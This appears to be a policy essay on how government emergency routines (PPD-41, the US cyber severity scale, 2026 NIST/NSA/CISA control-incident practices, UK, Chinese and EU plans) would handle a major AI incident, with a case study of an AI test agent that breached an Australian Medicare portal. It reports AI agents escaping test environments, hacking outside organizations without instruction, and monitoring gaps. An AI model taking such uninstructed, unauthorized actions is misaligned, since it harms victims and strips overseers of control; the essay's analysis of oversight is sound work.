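# How government standard operating procedures would shape the response to a major AI incident

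## Why governments respond to emergencies through routines

A standard operating procedure is a rule, written or habitual, that tells the members of an organization what to do when a recognized kind of event occurs. Armies, hospitals, police forces and ministries run on such rules, and governments use them in emergencies too. An epidemic, a cyberattack or a missile warning triggers a procedure that someone wrote after an earlier event of the same kind, or that developed through habit. In a major AI incident, officials would likewise turn first to the plans they already had, most of which date from emergencies caused by hostile states, hackers, accidents or disease. Whether those plans would fit depends partly on AI and partly on how large organizations behave under pressure, which political scientists have debated since the 1960s.

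Such procedures, or routines, make a response faster. A duty officer with a checklist does not have to work out at three in the morning whom to call. Routines also help people coordinate, which is harder to achieve. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) explained this with an example from American football. A team would get nowhere if each of its eleven players did what he thought the moment needed, or waited for individual instructions from the quarterback. Instead, the quarterback only has to call a play the team has rehearsed, and each player performs his part.

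Routines also make it easier to hold officials accountable, because a superior, an auditor or a court can judge their conduct against a rule. *The Fog of Organizations* (Peter Munson, 2013) borrows an example from the later book version of Allison's work, in which an airline has failed if passengers need to know the pilot's name to judge whether a flight will be safe. Any trained pilot who follows the procedure should fly much the same way, and an inspector can check whether the pilot followed it.

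The drawback of routines is that they standardize responses. Allison argued that, with fixed talent, time and money, a suitable routine gives better results on average than a fresh look at every case, but that unusual cases get slow or clumsy treatment. This drawback applies to emergencies with unfamiliar causes.

### The organizational process model

Allison's Model II, or the organizational process model, treats a government as a loose alliance of large organizations, each with its own share of the work. What people call a government's decision is then mostly the combined output of organizations doing what they have practiced. When China entered the Korean War in 1950, for instance, its leaders could decide to send soldiers, but they did not decide most of what the soldiers did next. The soldiers fought in platoons and companies, advancing and firing according to their army's fixed routines.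 Allison contrasted this model with Model I, which most analysts used in the 1960s. They explained a country's conduct as though the country were a single person with a purpose, and looked for the goal that would make a puzzling act reasonable. A third model deals with bargaining among senior officials.

An organization's repertoire, the full set of routines it can carry out at short notice, therefore limits what leaders can choose. On Allison's account, Tsar Nicholas II had only two options in the summer of 1914, full mobilization of the Russian army or none, because the army had no procedure for partial mobilization. Organizations build their repertoires by preparing for a few standard scenarios, and they stubbornly keep to those scenarios. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command designed its planes and trained its pilots for combat with enemy aircraft, and it changed little when ground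 troops in Vietnam needed close support.

When an event fits no routine, people have to look for a new response. In the model, staff look first for solutions close to the symptom, then for ones close to what they are already doing, and their training influences what they find. New resources also tend to go to existing work. In March 1940, General George Marshall asked for a branch of Army intelligence that would evaluate information. The intelligence staff grew, but the additions were used for work already under way, and at the end of 1941 the staff's main concern was still subversion.

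Leaders can "substantially disturb, but not substantially control" large organizations, in Allison's phrase. They choose which organization acts and which of its programs it runs, and they can make small changes to those programs. *Essence of Decision* (Allison and Zelikow 1999), the second edition of the book that grew out of the 1968 paper, gives a Soviet example. Nikita Khrushchev worried that American U-2 spy planes would find the nuclear missiles he was sending to Cuba, so he made sure that anti-aircraft missiles went ahead of them. But the anti-aircraft crews' standing orders apparently told them to fire only in response to an attack. When a U-2 flew over on October 14, 1962, Soviet air defenses noticed it and did nothing. Allison and Zelikow infer that whoever wrote the orders didn't know about Khrushchev's worry, though they leave open that the crews were unsure what they had seen.

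This suggests, as a crude forecasting rule, that an organization will do tomorrow roughly what it did today. The US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor had a war warning in late November 1941, and its commander knew that the local Japanese consul was burning papers, but the Navy followed the same routine on December 7 as on December 6. On this view, large changes in routine happen mostly after a disaster has discredited the old routines.

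### The missile sites in Cuba

The 1962 crisis also provided the model's best-known example. The Soviet Union went to great lengths to hide its missiles at sea. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen 2002) describes units that were given skis and felt boots so that the men would expect to go to the Arctic, and ship captains who learned their destination from sealed envelopes opened in the Atlantic. Troops stayed below decks in heat of 120 degrees Fahrenheit or more. But once the missiles reached their sites, the crews set them up where any aircraft overhead could see them.

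Soviet crews also set up the missiles in Cuba as they would have at home. Each medium-range site had the standard four launchers, and the launchers at the intermediate-range sites stood the regulation 750 feet apart. The crews brought a spare missile for each pair of launchers, as units in the western Soviet Union did, although an American counterstrike would almost certainly have destroyed the launchers before anyone could reload. They also built the warhead bunkers to standard dimensions, and Allison and Zelikow remark that the bunkers might otherwise have failed inspection.

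American photo interpreters could compare the missile sites in Cuba with pictures of the same layout in the Soviet Union and with a manual of missile construction that the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovsky had given to US intelligence. According to an October 1962 assessment in the State Department's published records, analysts expected the longer-range missile at two unfinished sites because these "closely resemble Soviet sites" that they already linked with that missile.

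The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in secret but built the launch sites without camouflage. Allison and Zelikow attribute this contrast to the different organizations that did the two jobs, rather than to a single Soviet purpose such as wanting Washington to see the missiles. A special group in the General Staff planned the shipment with the intelligence services, which were practiced in secrecy. Missile regiments built the sites. They had never camouflaged such work in the Soviet Union, and they gave priority to their orders to be ready by early November.

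Other explanations compete with this one. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, General Yesin, who took part in the deployment, blames the planning. He says that few officers were told of the plan and none of them was a missile specialist, so nobody adapted the normal concealment procedures to the Cuban landscape. Hansen blames the landscape, since Soviet doctrine preferred woods and Cuba's were too sparse to cover a launch complex with its concrete slabs, fuel trucks and cables. *Rethinking Allison's Models*, by the political scientists Bendor and Hammond (1992), allows that the standard layout may have had sound engineering reasons. Terrain cannot fully explain the poor concealment, because the crews obscured a good deal with nets and painted canvas covers after President Kennedy announced the discovery on October 22. Yesin's account is harder to reconcile with Allison and Zelikow's on whether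 the regiments had a concealment routine at all. In both accounts, the regiments followed rules suited to another country, and nobody with the authority to change those rules did so in time.

American intelligence also found the missiles by following routines. Eisenhower administration officials had created the U-2 program and the system for interpreting its film without Cuba in mind. In the first days of October 1962, analysts following ordinary procedure noticed that separate reports pointed to one district in western Cuba. They drew up a "target card" for the district, which put it in line for a flight. The existing routine worked well in this emergency, although the American nuclear alert later that month created new risks of accident.

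### What a method leaves out of the count

A routine can govern what an organization measures as well as what it does. Lynn Eden, of Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), found an example in US nuclear planning. Fire did massive damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but US war plans counted only blast damage for more than half a century, according to CISAC's summary of Eden's 2004 book, *Whole World on Fire*. The summary also cites recent work by a small group of researchers, who find that mass fire from modern weapons often does more damage than blast, and does so predictably.

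Eden attributes the neglect of fire damage to the routines planners used to solve problems. They had a method for predicting what blast would do to a building. Research and weapons tests refined that method, and each refinement made blast seem more like the effect to calculate, but the method still left out fire. The sociologist David Cunningham, reviewing the book, repeats the physicist Theodore Postol's remark that in the tests of the early 1950s, everything had burned down and the investigators were worrying about whether a nail had come out of a wall.

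In a hostile review of the book, Physics Today's *Whole World on Fire*, a specialist suggested that Eden, as a newcomer to the field, had rediscovered a familiar fact and mistaken it for a conspiracy. That criticism misses the organizational claim, which doesn't require a conspiracy. An office may employ many people who know that cities burn and still leave fire out of its estimates if its method has no step for including it. The omission is better established than its size, because the figure for the harm left out depends on a few researchers' calculations.

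### How much of the model survives its critics

*Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner 1972) argues that explaining policy through bureaucracy lets presidents off too lightly. A president appoints the heads of the agencies, decides who gets a hearing, shapes budgets, and can give a job to one agency instead of another. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy relied on his brother Robert, whose post as attorney general gave him no claim to a part in the decision. Kennedy also vetoed his advisers' decision to bomb an anti-aircraft base after a U-2 was lost. Krasner thought agencies make policy on their own only where the president is not paying attention. He also worried that if agencies decide policy, voters have nobody to hold responsible. He argued that no model of incremental change could explain President Nixon's visit to China, which broke with past policy.

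Much of Krasner's argument is right, but he conceded that standard procedures are rational, because searching for alternatives takes time and effort, and that the procedures best suited to a new policy would probably not exist when a leader first wanted them. His argument is strongest when a president has months to act. In the first hours of an emergency, attention is scarce and a president can choose only among agencies as they are. If anything, his objection makes leaders responsible earlier, since leaders who can choose routines can also order new ones in advance and be held responsible if they don't.

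Bendor and Hammond went after the logic. It is often hard, they complained, to tell what the models assume, and many of the propositions do not follow from the assumptions anyway. Their sharpest point is that Model II treats simple rules as though they must produce simple behavior. They offer a counterexample in one line of arithmetic:

x(next) = k · x · (1 − x)

Each value depends only on the one before it. With k = 3.7 and a starting value of 0.4, the sequence runs 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444, 0.913, 0.293, and continues to vary irregularly even though no step is random. Chess, a favorite metaphor of Allison's, has six kinds of piece and roughly 10^120 possible games.

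Two of Bendor and Hammond's cases come close to emergency management. A disaster-relief agency could follow a fixed script and still behave unpredictably, because disasters differ. An organization with many rules may also be hard to predict, because several rules with vague triggers apply at once and an observer cannot tell which one officials will pick. Bendor and Hammond also held that an organization can outperform its individual members, since it can divide a problem among specialists who work on the parts at the same time.

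These criticisms rule out the strong form of the forecasting rule, that a government's response can be predicted from its manuals alone. Allison had offered his propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less", and the preface to the 1999 edition acknowledges that new evidence had shown some of the original explanations to be wrong. A narrower claim still holds. Improvisation aside, officials in the first hours can carry out only what their organizations already know how to do, and each organization will do its share in its own way. Officials are also apt to overlook whatever no procedure measures. Even Bendor and Hammond called the chapters on bureaucratic routines pioneering, and their point about overlapping rules is a useful addition, because it may be quite unclear which routine a new kind of event will trigger.

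### Major AI incidents and their causes

A major AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, harm on a scale that calls for a national response, whatever the cause. The cause still matters to the response, and there are three to keep apart. A state may use AI against another state. Criminals may use it for gain. Or an AI system may act without instruction from anybody. In the first two cases people chose to do harm, and AI is their tool. Such attacks are no longer rare: Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that US agencies and critical infrastructure face more and more of them. Official documents draw the lines a little differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US standards institute, distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction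 or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal documents have used for AI since September 2026.)

The third cause has had an official US definition since October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. Agents are systems that can act on their own in pursuit of a goal. The limits may be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight.

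"Uninstructed" here means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agent has followed an instruction, so the agencies would not treat its action as the primary cause of a control incident. Officials therefore need to know something about the cause before they can apply the label. A control incident may harm nobody outside the company that runs the agent, and only the gravest would count as major AI incidents. The severe case, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very hard or impossible, is called loss of control.

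NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from the older category of cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being told to. But an agent might instead move machinery, contact outsiders or carry out financial transactions without authorization, perhaps without any computer being attacked in the usual sense. An incident desk that starts by asking which system the intruder hit would have no place to record such an event, just as the otherwise sound method used by Eden's planners had no place for fire.

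Routines for dealing with hostile states have a different problem because they assume Model I. In Allison's reconstruction, deterrence works through the opponent's own calculation. The ability to strike back makes an attack less likely because the attacker expects retaliation to be more likely and more damaging. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of deterrence, stated that the theory assumes actors consciously calculate their advantages from a consistent set of values. A foreign government fits that description reasonably well, but an AI system that has acted without instruction fits it only in some respects.

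| What routines for hostile states assume | Does it hold when an AI system acts without instruction? |
|---|---|
| There is an adversary with aims | In part. An agent pursues a goal, often one that its operator gave it, but the harm may be a by-product, and officials cannot safely infer a strategy from it. |
| Threats can deter the adversary | Doubtful. The agent may not weigh retaliation at all, and officials may have no channel through which to threaten it. Penalties can still influence the company that trained it or the operator that runs it. |
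| The adversary belongs to someone | In part. The system has a developer and an operator, and they may be able to shut it down, but neither ordered the action. In a loss of control, neither can readily stop it. |

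## The plans that would be triggered by an AI incident today

American officials facing a major AI incident in late 2026 would start with plans for responding to cyberattacks, partly by design. The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's July 2025 strategy, asked agencies to add AI to their existing response doctrine, according to *AI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST slide deck by Raunak and Cihon. Allison would have expected officials to start close to what they already do. The choice is also defensible, because officials already know whom to call under the cyber plans and several of the best-known AI incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins.

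### Who does what under the 2016 directive

The main American document is Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), which President Obama issued in July 2016. MeriTalk reported at the time that his homeland security adviser, Lisa Monaco, introduced it by saying it would help answer a question she had heard too often from companies and citizens after an attack: "who do I call for help?"

The answer depends on the kind of help. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the text of the directive, divides the federal response into three jobs that go on at the same time, each with its own lead agency:

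- Threat response means pursuing whoever is behind the incident. The FBI leads it for the Department of Justice. Agents collect evidence at the victim's site, link related incidents, work out who was responsible and look for ways to disrupt them.
- Asset response means helping the victim. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, today through CISA. Its staff help to protect systems and limit the damage, and they warn others who may have the same weakness.
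- Intelligence support means building a picture of the threat and finding the gaps in what the government knows. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.

The victim's own job is to keep its business going and deal with customers, regulators and the press. If the victim is a private company, the government normally stays out of this work. The federal department responsible for the victim's industry tries to find out how much harm the incident is doing. Obama's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) lists these departments, including Energy for the power supply, the Treasury for banks, Health and Human Services for hospitals, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The list does not include AI as an industry. An AI developer would most naturally fall under information technology, which is Homeland Security's responsibility.

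PPD-41 covers cyber incidents even when there is no attacker. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" computers, networks, the data on them, or infrastructure that computers control. Its opening paragraph mentions malfunction, human error and acts of nature alongside malicious activity. If an AI agent broke into a company's network without instruction, that would therefore be a cyber incident under the directive, and the three lead agencies would have a clear basis for acting.

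The directive does, however, divide the work with an attacker in mind. It puts the Department of Justice in charge of threat response because significant incidents will often involve "at least the possibility of a nation-state actor". The threat-response tasks it lists suit an investigation that starts at the victim's premises and works outward to a culprit. In a control incident, the developer or operator would hold much of the important evidence, including the agent's instructions, its activity logs and the model itself. The directive provides for affected organizations and for adversaries, and the developer may be neither. Federal agencies can still invite the developer to take part, but that depends on somebody realizing early enough that an AI system was the source.

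### The coordination group

Agencies handle most cyber incidents through their ordinary channels. For a "significant" incident, the directive has them form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The group is normally made up of the three leads and the departments responsible for the affected industries, but state governments, foreign partners and private companies can join as needed.

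The senior committees of the National Security Council can order agencies to form such a group. So can the Cyber Response Group, a standing body of officials from across the government that coordinates cyber policy. Any two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group can also request that a group be formed. Agencies must form one without waiting for a request when a significant incident affects infrastructure that Homeland Security has identified in advance and whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country.

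Suppose an AI agent being tested at an American lab gets into a hospital chain's network, and the hospitals begin turning patients away. The hospitals call the FBI or CISA, and whichever agency hears first must quickly alert the others. The FBI looks for an intruder, CISA helps the hospitals isolate their systems, and intelligence analysts check whether a foreign service is involved. Health and Human Services joins because it is responsible for hospitals. The danger to patients makes the incident count as significant, so two of these agencies can have a coordination group set up within hours. The lab may be the only party able to stop the agent at its source, but it has no set role in this sequence.

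The coordination group exists to produce "unity of effort", but it cannot command agencies, which keep control of their own people and equipment unless their heads agree otherwise. This allows the division of labor that Bendor and Hammond valued, but it also means that no member of the group can order another agency to drop its own priorities. Disputes go up to the Cyber Response Group or higher.

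Under Obama's annex, if an incident has physical effects, the cyber group combines with the group that manages those effects under the general disaster plan, the National Response Framework. That would matter if an AI agent interfered with machinery or a power grid. The Secretary of Defense handles incidents on military networks, and the Director of National Intelligence handles those on intelligence networks, so who was in charge could depend on where an agent turned up. When an incident hits several federal agencies, each decides when to restart its own affected systems, after receiving a written recommendation from the White House budget office and the lead agencies. The cyber group dissolves once a single agency's powers and resources are enough for the response, or once the special coordination procedures are no longer needed. A review then goes to the Cyber Response Group within 30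 days, and agencies are to change their procedures in light of it.

That last requirement gives American cyber officials a way to revise their routines after each major incident, but the review happens only if the incident led to a coordination group. If nobody treated an AI incident as a significant cyber incident, the routines would stay the same.

### The severity scale and the unfinished plan

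The annex required Homeland Security to write a national plan within 180 days. The resulting National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, explains how to carry out the directive. It contains a common severity scale so that the FBI, CISA and the White House mean the same thing when they call an incident serious. Matthews describes the scale's six levels in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

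| Level | Color | What officials expect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | An unconfirmed or insignificant event |
| 1 | Green | Wider consequences are unlikely |
| 2 | Yellow | Wider consequences are possible |
| 3 | Orange | A measurable effect on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests |
| 4 | Red | A severe incident with significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives |

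In the 2016 plan, an incident at level 3 or above counts as significant, which brings in the coordination group. The levels measure harm, and harm from an AI system can be as large as harm from any other source. The original scale also had columns for an intruder's observed actions and apparent intent, which are harder to fill in when there is no intruder in the usual sense.

CISA published a draft revision of the plan in December 2024 and took public comments until February 14, 2025. It has not finalized the revision, which Matthews still describes as a draft. The delay makes little difference to whom to call, because the draft keeps the FBI in charge of the threat and CISA in charge of helping victims, with intelligence officials in support and a coordination group over the whole response. The draft's age is a bigger problem, because CISA finished it about a year and a half before AI agents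 began breaking into outside companies in large numbers, so it could not reflect lessons from those cases.

In November 2026, CISA gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (2026). The guidance uses terms familiar from military and intelligence planning. It may get bad news to the agency's leaders faster, whatever caused the emergency, but it is an internal document and does not determine what other agencies would do.

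### Ten practices for the companies

The newest American document starts instead with the companies that build AI agents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA responded with their ten practices.

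The practices follow an incident through five stages. To prepare, a company builds technical controls around its agents and gets its staff ready. To detect trouble, it watches for unexpected activity and checks and protects its monitoring tools. It responds by preserving evidence and limiting or shutting down the agent's activity. To recover, it verifies that containment holds and strengthens it before letting agents run again. Finally, it reports by coordinating with those affected, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

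Much of the advice on preparation is ordinary cybersecurity. Companies should give an agent only the access its task needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and state the task's limits in its instructions. Other advice reflects how agents differ from ordinary software. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their surroundings. They single out any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights (the numerical values that make up the model) or run a model unmonitored. They also want companies to stop agents from communicating with one another outside intended channels.

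The agencies also want each company to have a control policy that sets out its response to defined scenarios, a system that enforces the policy automatically, and a fast way to block or terminate an agent. Each company should run drills and have a way for outsiders to report that one of its agents has turned up in their systems. Johnson adds that the agencies want executives to be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. However, Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring because people could not read so much data.

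The practices are therefore the closest American match to an incident in which an AI acts without anyone's instruction. They also cover near-misses, in which an incident was foreseeable or imminent but did not happen. They are meant for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that only deploy such agents may also choose to apply them. No company has to follow them, and any legal duty to report an incident comes from elsewhere. They call for companies to notify the government but do not specify which agency then leads a national response.

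There is not yet a common way to grade a control incident. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave a shared set of scores to future work. One laboratory could therefore report an event as minor while another reports the same event as severe, and neither report would translate directly into a level on the national cyber scale.

Even the definition of a control incident differs slightly between official texts. The practices include incidents that stay inside the company, but the NSA (2026) announcement of the same document described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a laboratory would meet the first definition and might well fail the second. An analyst who had read only the announcement could disregard a report of that incident, although it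 might be the most useful early warning the government got.

### The White House task force

President Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, a venture capitalist Trump had put in charge of the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense. The members also include the vice president, the secretaries of defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

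The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. This started a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so the deadline is February 12, 2027. The members asked the President's science advisers for a report on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biology and other dual-use work, and "model control and accountability". The third area comes closest to covering the uninstructed agent. The members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg.

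Michael has the most important assignment for emergency response, which is to build a system for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The task force's leaders have told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but they have not yet said publicly what would happen to a company that was late. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord that AI chief executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

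The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, Stan reports. Submitting a form through a public website does not necessarily endanger any computer or network. If nothing else happened, PPD-41 would be of little use. The October practices would still cover the case as an unauthorized interaction with an outside party, provided that nobody had told the model to submit the applications.

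CISA, the agency that would help the victims of a break-in, has been missing from public discussion of the task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller 2026), experts warn that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. CISA may still be involved out of public view, and it did help write the October practices. But a warning that reached Michael's system would have to pass from the Pentagon to CISA before it helped a hospital or a power company, and no published procedure yet covers that step.

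The task force is a policy body with a deadline, and nothing above puts it in charge of an emergency. If a cyber incident happened today, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office would still lead the response. Clayton is the obvious link between the task force and those agencies, because his office already has the intelligence role under PPD-41. In an AI crisis, the White House might well turn to the task force first, since its members have the President's attention. That would fit Krasner's view of presidential power, but it would leave officials with two groups coordinating the response and no written rule for dividing the work.

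### China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

China has gone further than the United States in naming AI in its general emergency plan. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national plan in February 2025 that includes AI security incidents. The plan sets the framework for more specific ones. It grades emergencies on four levels, from ordinary to especially major, and the grade determines how high in the government the response goes. Local authorities do much of the early work.

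The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates an older plan, from 2017, for cyber incidents. Its definition of an incident covers human causes, defects and failures in hardware or software, and natural disasters, so, like PPD-41, it can apply when there is no attacker. In 2025 China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, added a response guide for generative AI. The guide classifies and grades incidents and covers preparation, monitoring, response and review by AI service providers. It is guidance rather than law, and it is aimed more at services such as chatbots than at agents running uncontrolled in someone else's network. Naming AI in the national plan should still save time, because local officials don't have to argue that an AI failure is an emergency. It is much less clear how well the separate plans would work together.

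The United Kingdom uses the same general arrangement for emergencies of every kind. The subject of the emergency determines which department leads the response. If the problem is too big for that department alone, ministers and officials meet in COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it. The government describes the system in the *Amber Book*, which it updated in 2025. COBR can meet before anyone has established the cause, which is an advantage in the first hours of a confusing event.

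Choosing the lead department would be difficult. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would be the natural candidate because it is responsible for AI policy and houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. But if the first sign were a computer intrusion, the National Cyber Security Centre would begin the technical response. It defines the highest of its six incident categories, a national cyber emergency, as a cyberattack. If the first sign were a failing hospital or power line, the health or energy department might begin the response instead.

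British planning also depends on a national risk assessment, published in shortened form as the National Risk Register. Officials estimate the likelihood of malicious risks over two years. Since 2023 they have used five years for non-malicious risks, which would seem to include an AI acting without instructions. The 2023 register treated AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that changes other risks, rather than as an emergency with its own worst-case scenario. A short horizon keeps planners focused on dangers they can describe well, but it can leave them without a plan for a danger that seemed remote at the last assessment, especially in AI, which can change a lot in two years.

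The European Union's arrangement is narrower. In June 2025 the Council of the EU, where the member governments meet, adopted a blueprint for managing cyber crises, replacing one from 2017. The blueprint is a recommendation, and member states remain in charge of responses on their own territory. National incident teams share technical information through one network, and senior cyber officials coordinate through another, EU-CyCLONe. The Council handles crises that need political decisions.

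The blueprint applies to large-scale cybersecurity incidents, which EU law defines as incidents that cause more disruption than one member state can handle or that significantly affect at least two. An incident must involve damage to data or network services, regardless of who or what caused it. A runaway agent that spread through the networks of several countries would qualify. An agent that moved money or deceived people through accounts it was allowed to use might not. If it did not, the EU would have to rely on its general crisis arrangements and on the duties that its AI Act places on companies.

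| Country or bloc | Plan | Lead agency | Trigger | Is an uninstructed AI action covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | PPD-41 and the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016, revision in draft) | FBI for the threat, CISA for victims, Director of National Intelligence for intelligence | A cyber incident; a coordination group if it is significant (level 3 or above) | Partly. It must endanger computers, networks, data or infrastructure that computers control. |
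| United States | Ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA (2026) | None; the company runs its own response | A control incident or near-miss | Yes, but the practices are voluntary and mainly for those who train or test agents. |
| China | National emergency plan (2025), cyber incident plan (2017), generative AI guide (2025) | Local or national authorities by grade; the Cyberspace Administration for cyber incidents | An emergency in one of four grades | Probably. The national plan names AI security incidents, but the AI guide is mainly for service providers. |
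| United Kingdom | *Amber Book* and COBR | A lead department, probably Science, Innovation and Technology | An emergency too large for one department | Yes in principle, whatever the cause, though the choice of lead may depend on the first symptom. |
| European Union | Cyber crisis blueprint (2025) | Member states, coordinating through EU-CyCLONe and the Council | Disruption beyond one state's capacity, or a significant impact on at least two | Partly. It must damage data or network services. |

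## Getting the first warning to the people who must act

Every plan described so far starts with a report. Officials can form a coordination group or call a COBR meeting only after they learn of an incident. In an AI incident, the first people to know may work for a company that has no duty to tell the government.

In June 2026, in the best-documented example, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach did little damage, but news of it took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. In November a minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline.

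### The agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement in Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding the figure.

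Early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States, the date some reports give), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the non-public part of the statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

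Nobody had told the agent to break in, so this was a control incident as the American agencies use the term. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described it as minor in terms of personal privacy, which is one reason it makes a useful test. No hospital was closing and no power line was down, so officials had only the warning to go on.

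### Where the 92 days went

| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | At most 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| August 12 to September 10 | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| September 10 to 19 | 9 days | Services Australia, then the technical cyber agency |

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but may have found it somewhat earlier. The team was reviewing what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and had begun only because OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. Without the July incident, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find the June one. This part of the delay came from the routine of checking agents' behavior after the fact. Services Australia did not notice the intrusion either. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian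 Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes Ax Sharma, a security researcher, who argued that if one of the best-resourced laboratories could not see its own agent doing this in real time, other organizations should assume that they couldn't either without dedicated monitoring.

A different routine explains the next 29 days. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving the Australian agencies a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on a blog that tracks AI incidents. A company can reasonably want to finish investigating first, since an early report may be wrong and cause needless alarm, but waiting did not make OpenAI's report accurate. In its September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to credentials,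 but its public statement at the end of the month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

The company also notified the affected bodies at different times. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on September 10, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on September 18 and the Institute of Health and Welfare on September 24 (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Until the later notices went out, no agency could have known from its own email that four public bodies were involved.

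The last nine days passed inside the government. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on Thursday, September 10, in an inbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, much as an outside researcher would report a flaw in a website, and Services Australia treated it as that kind of report. Staff checked the inbox once a day and reached the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend they began testing whether the flaw was real. The agency's security operations center worked around the clock, and its analysts continued the checks on Monday night, but emails to the inbox did not go straight to the center.

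On Tuesday, September 15, the staff confirmed the vulnerability, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which runs the national cyber security center. Taking five days, including a weekend, to deal with a reported flaw is not unusual. The news took four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian.

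Under the vulnerability routine, staff checked whether the flaw existed and then fixed it. How the sender had found the flaw mattered little for this work, but it mattered most to the prime minister and the AI Safety Institute, because an AI agent had found and used the flaw without instruction. The email included that fact from the start, but nobody responsible for acting on it saw it for nine days.

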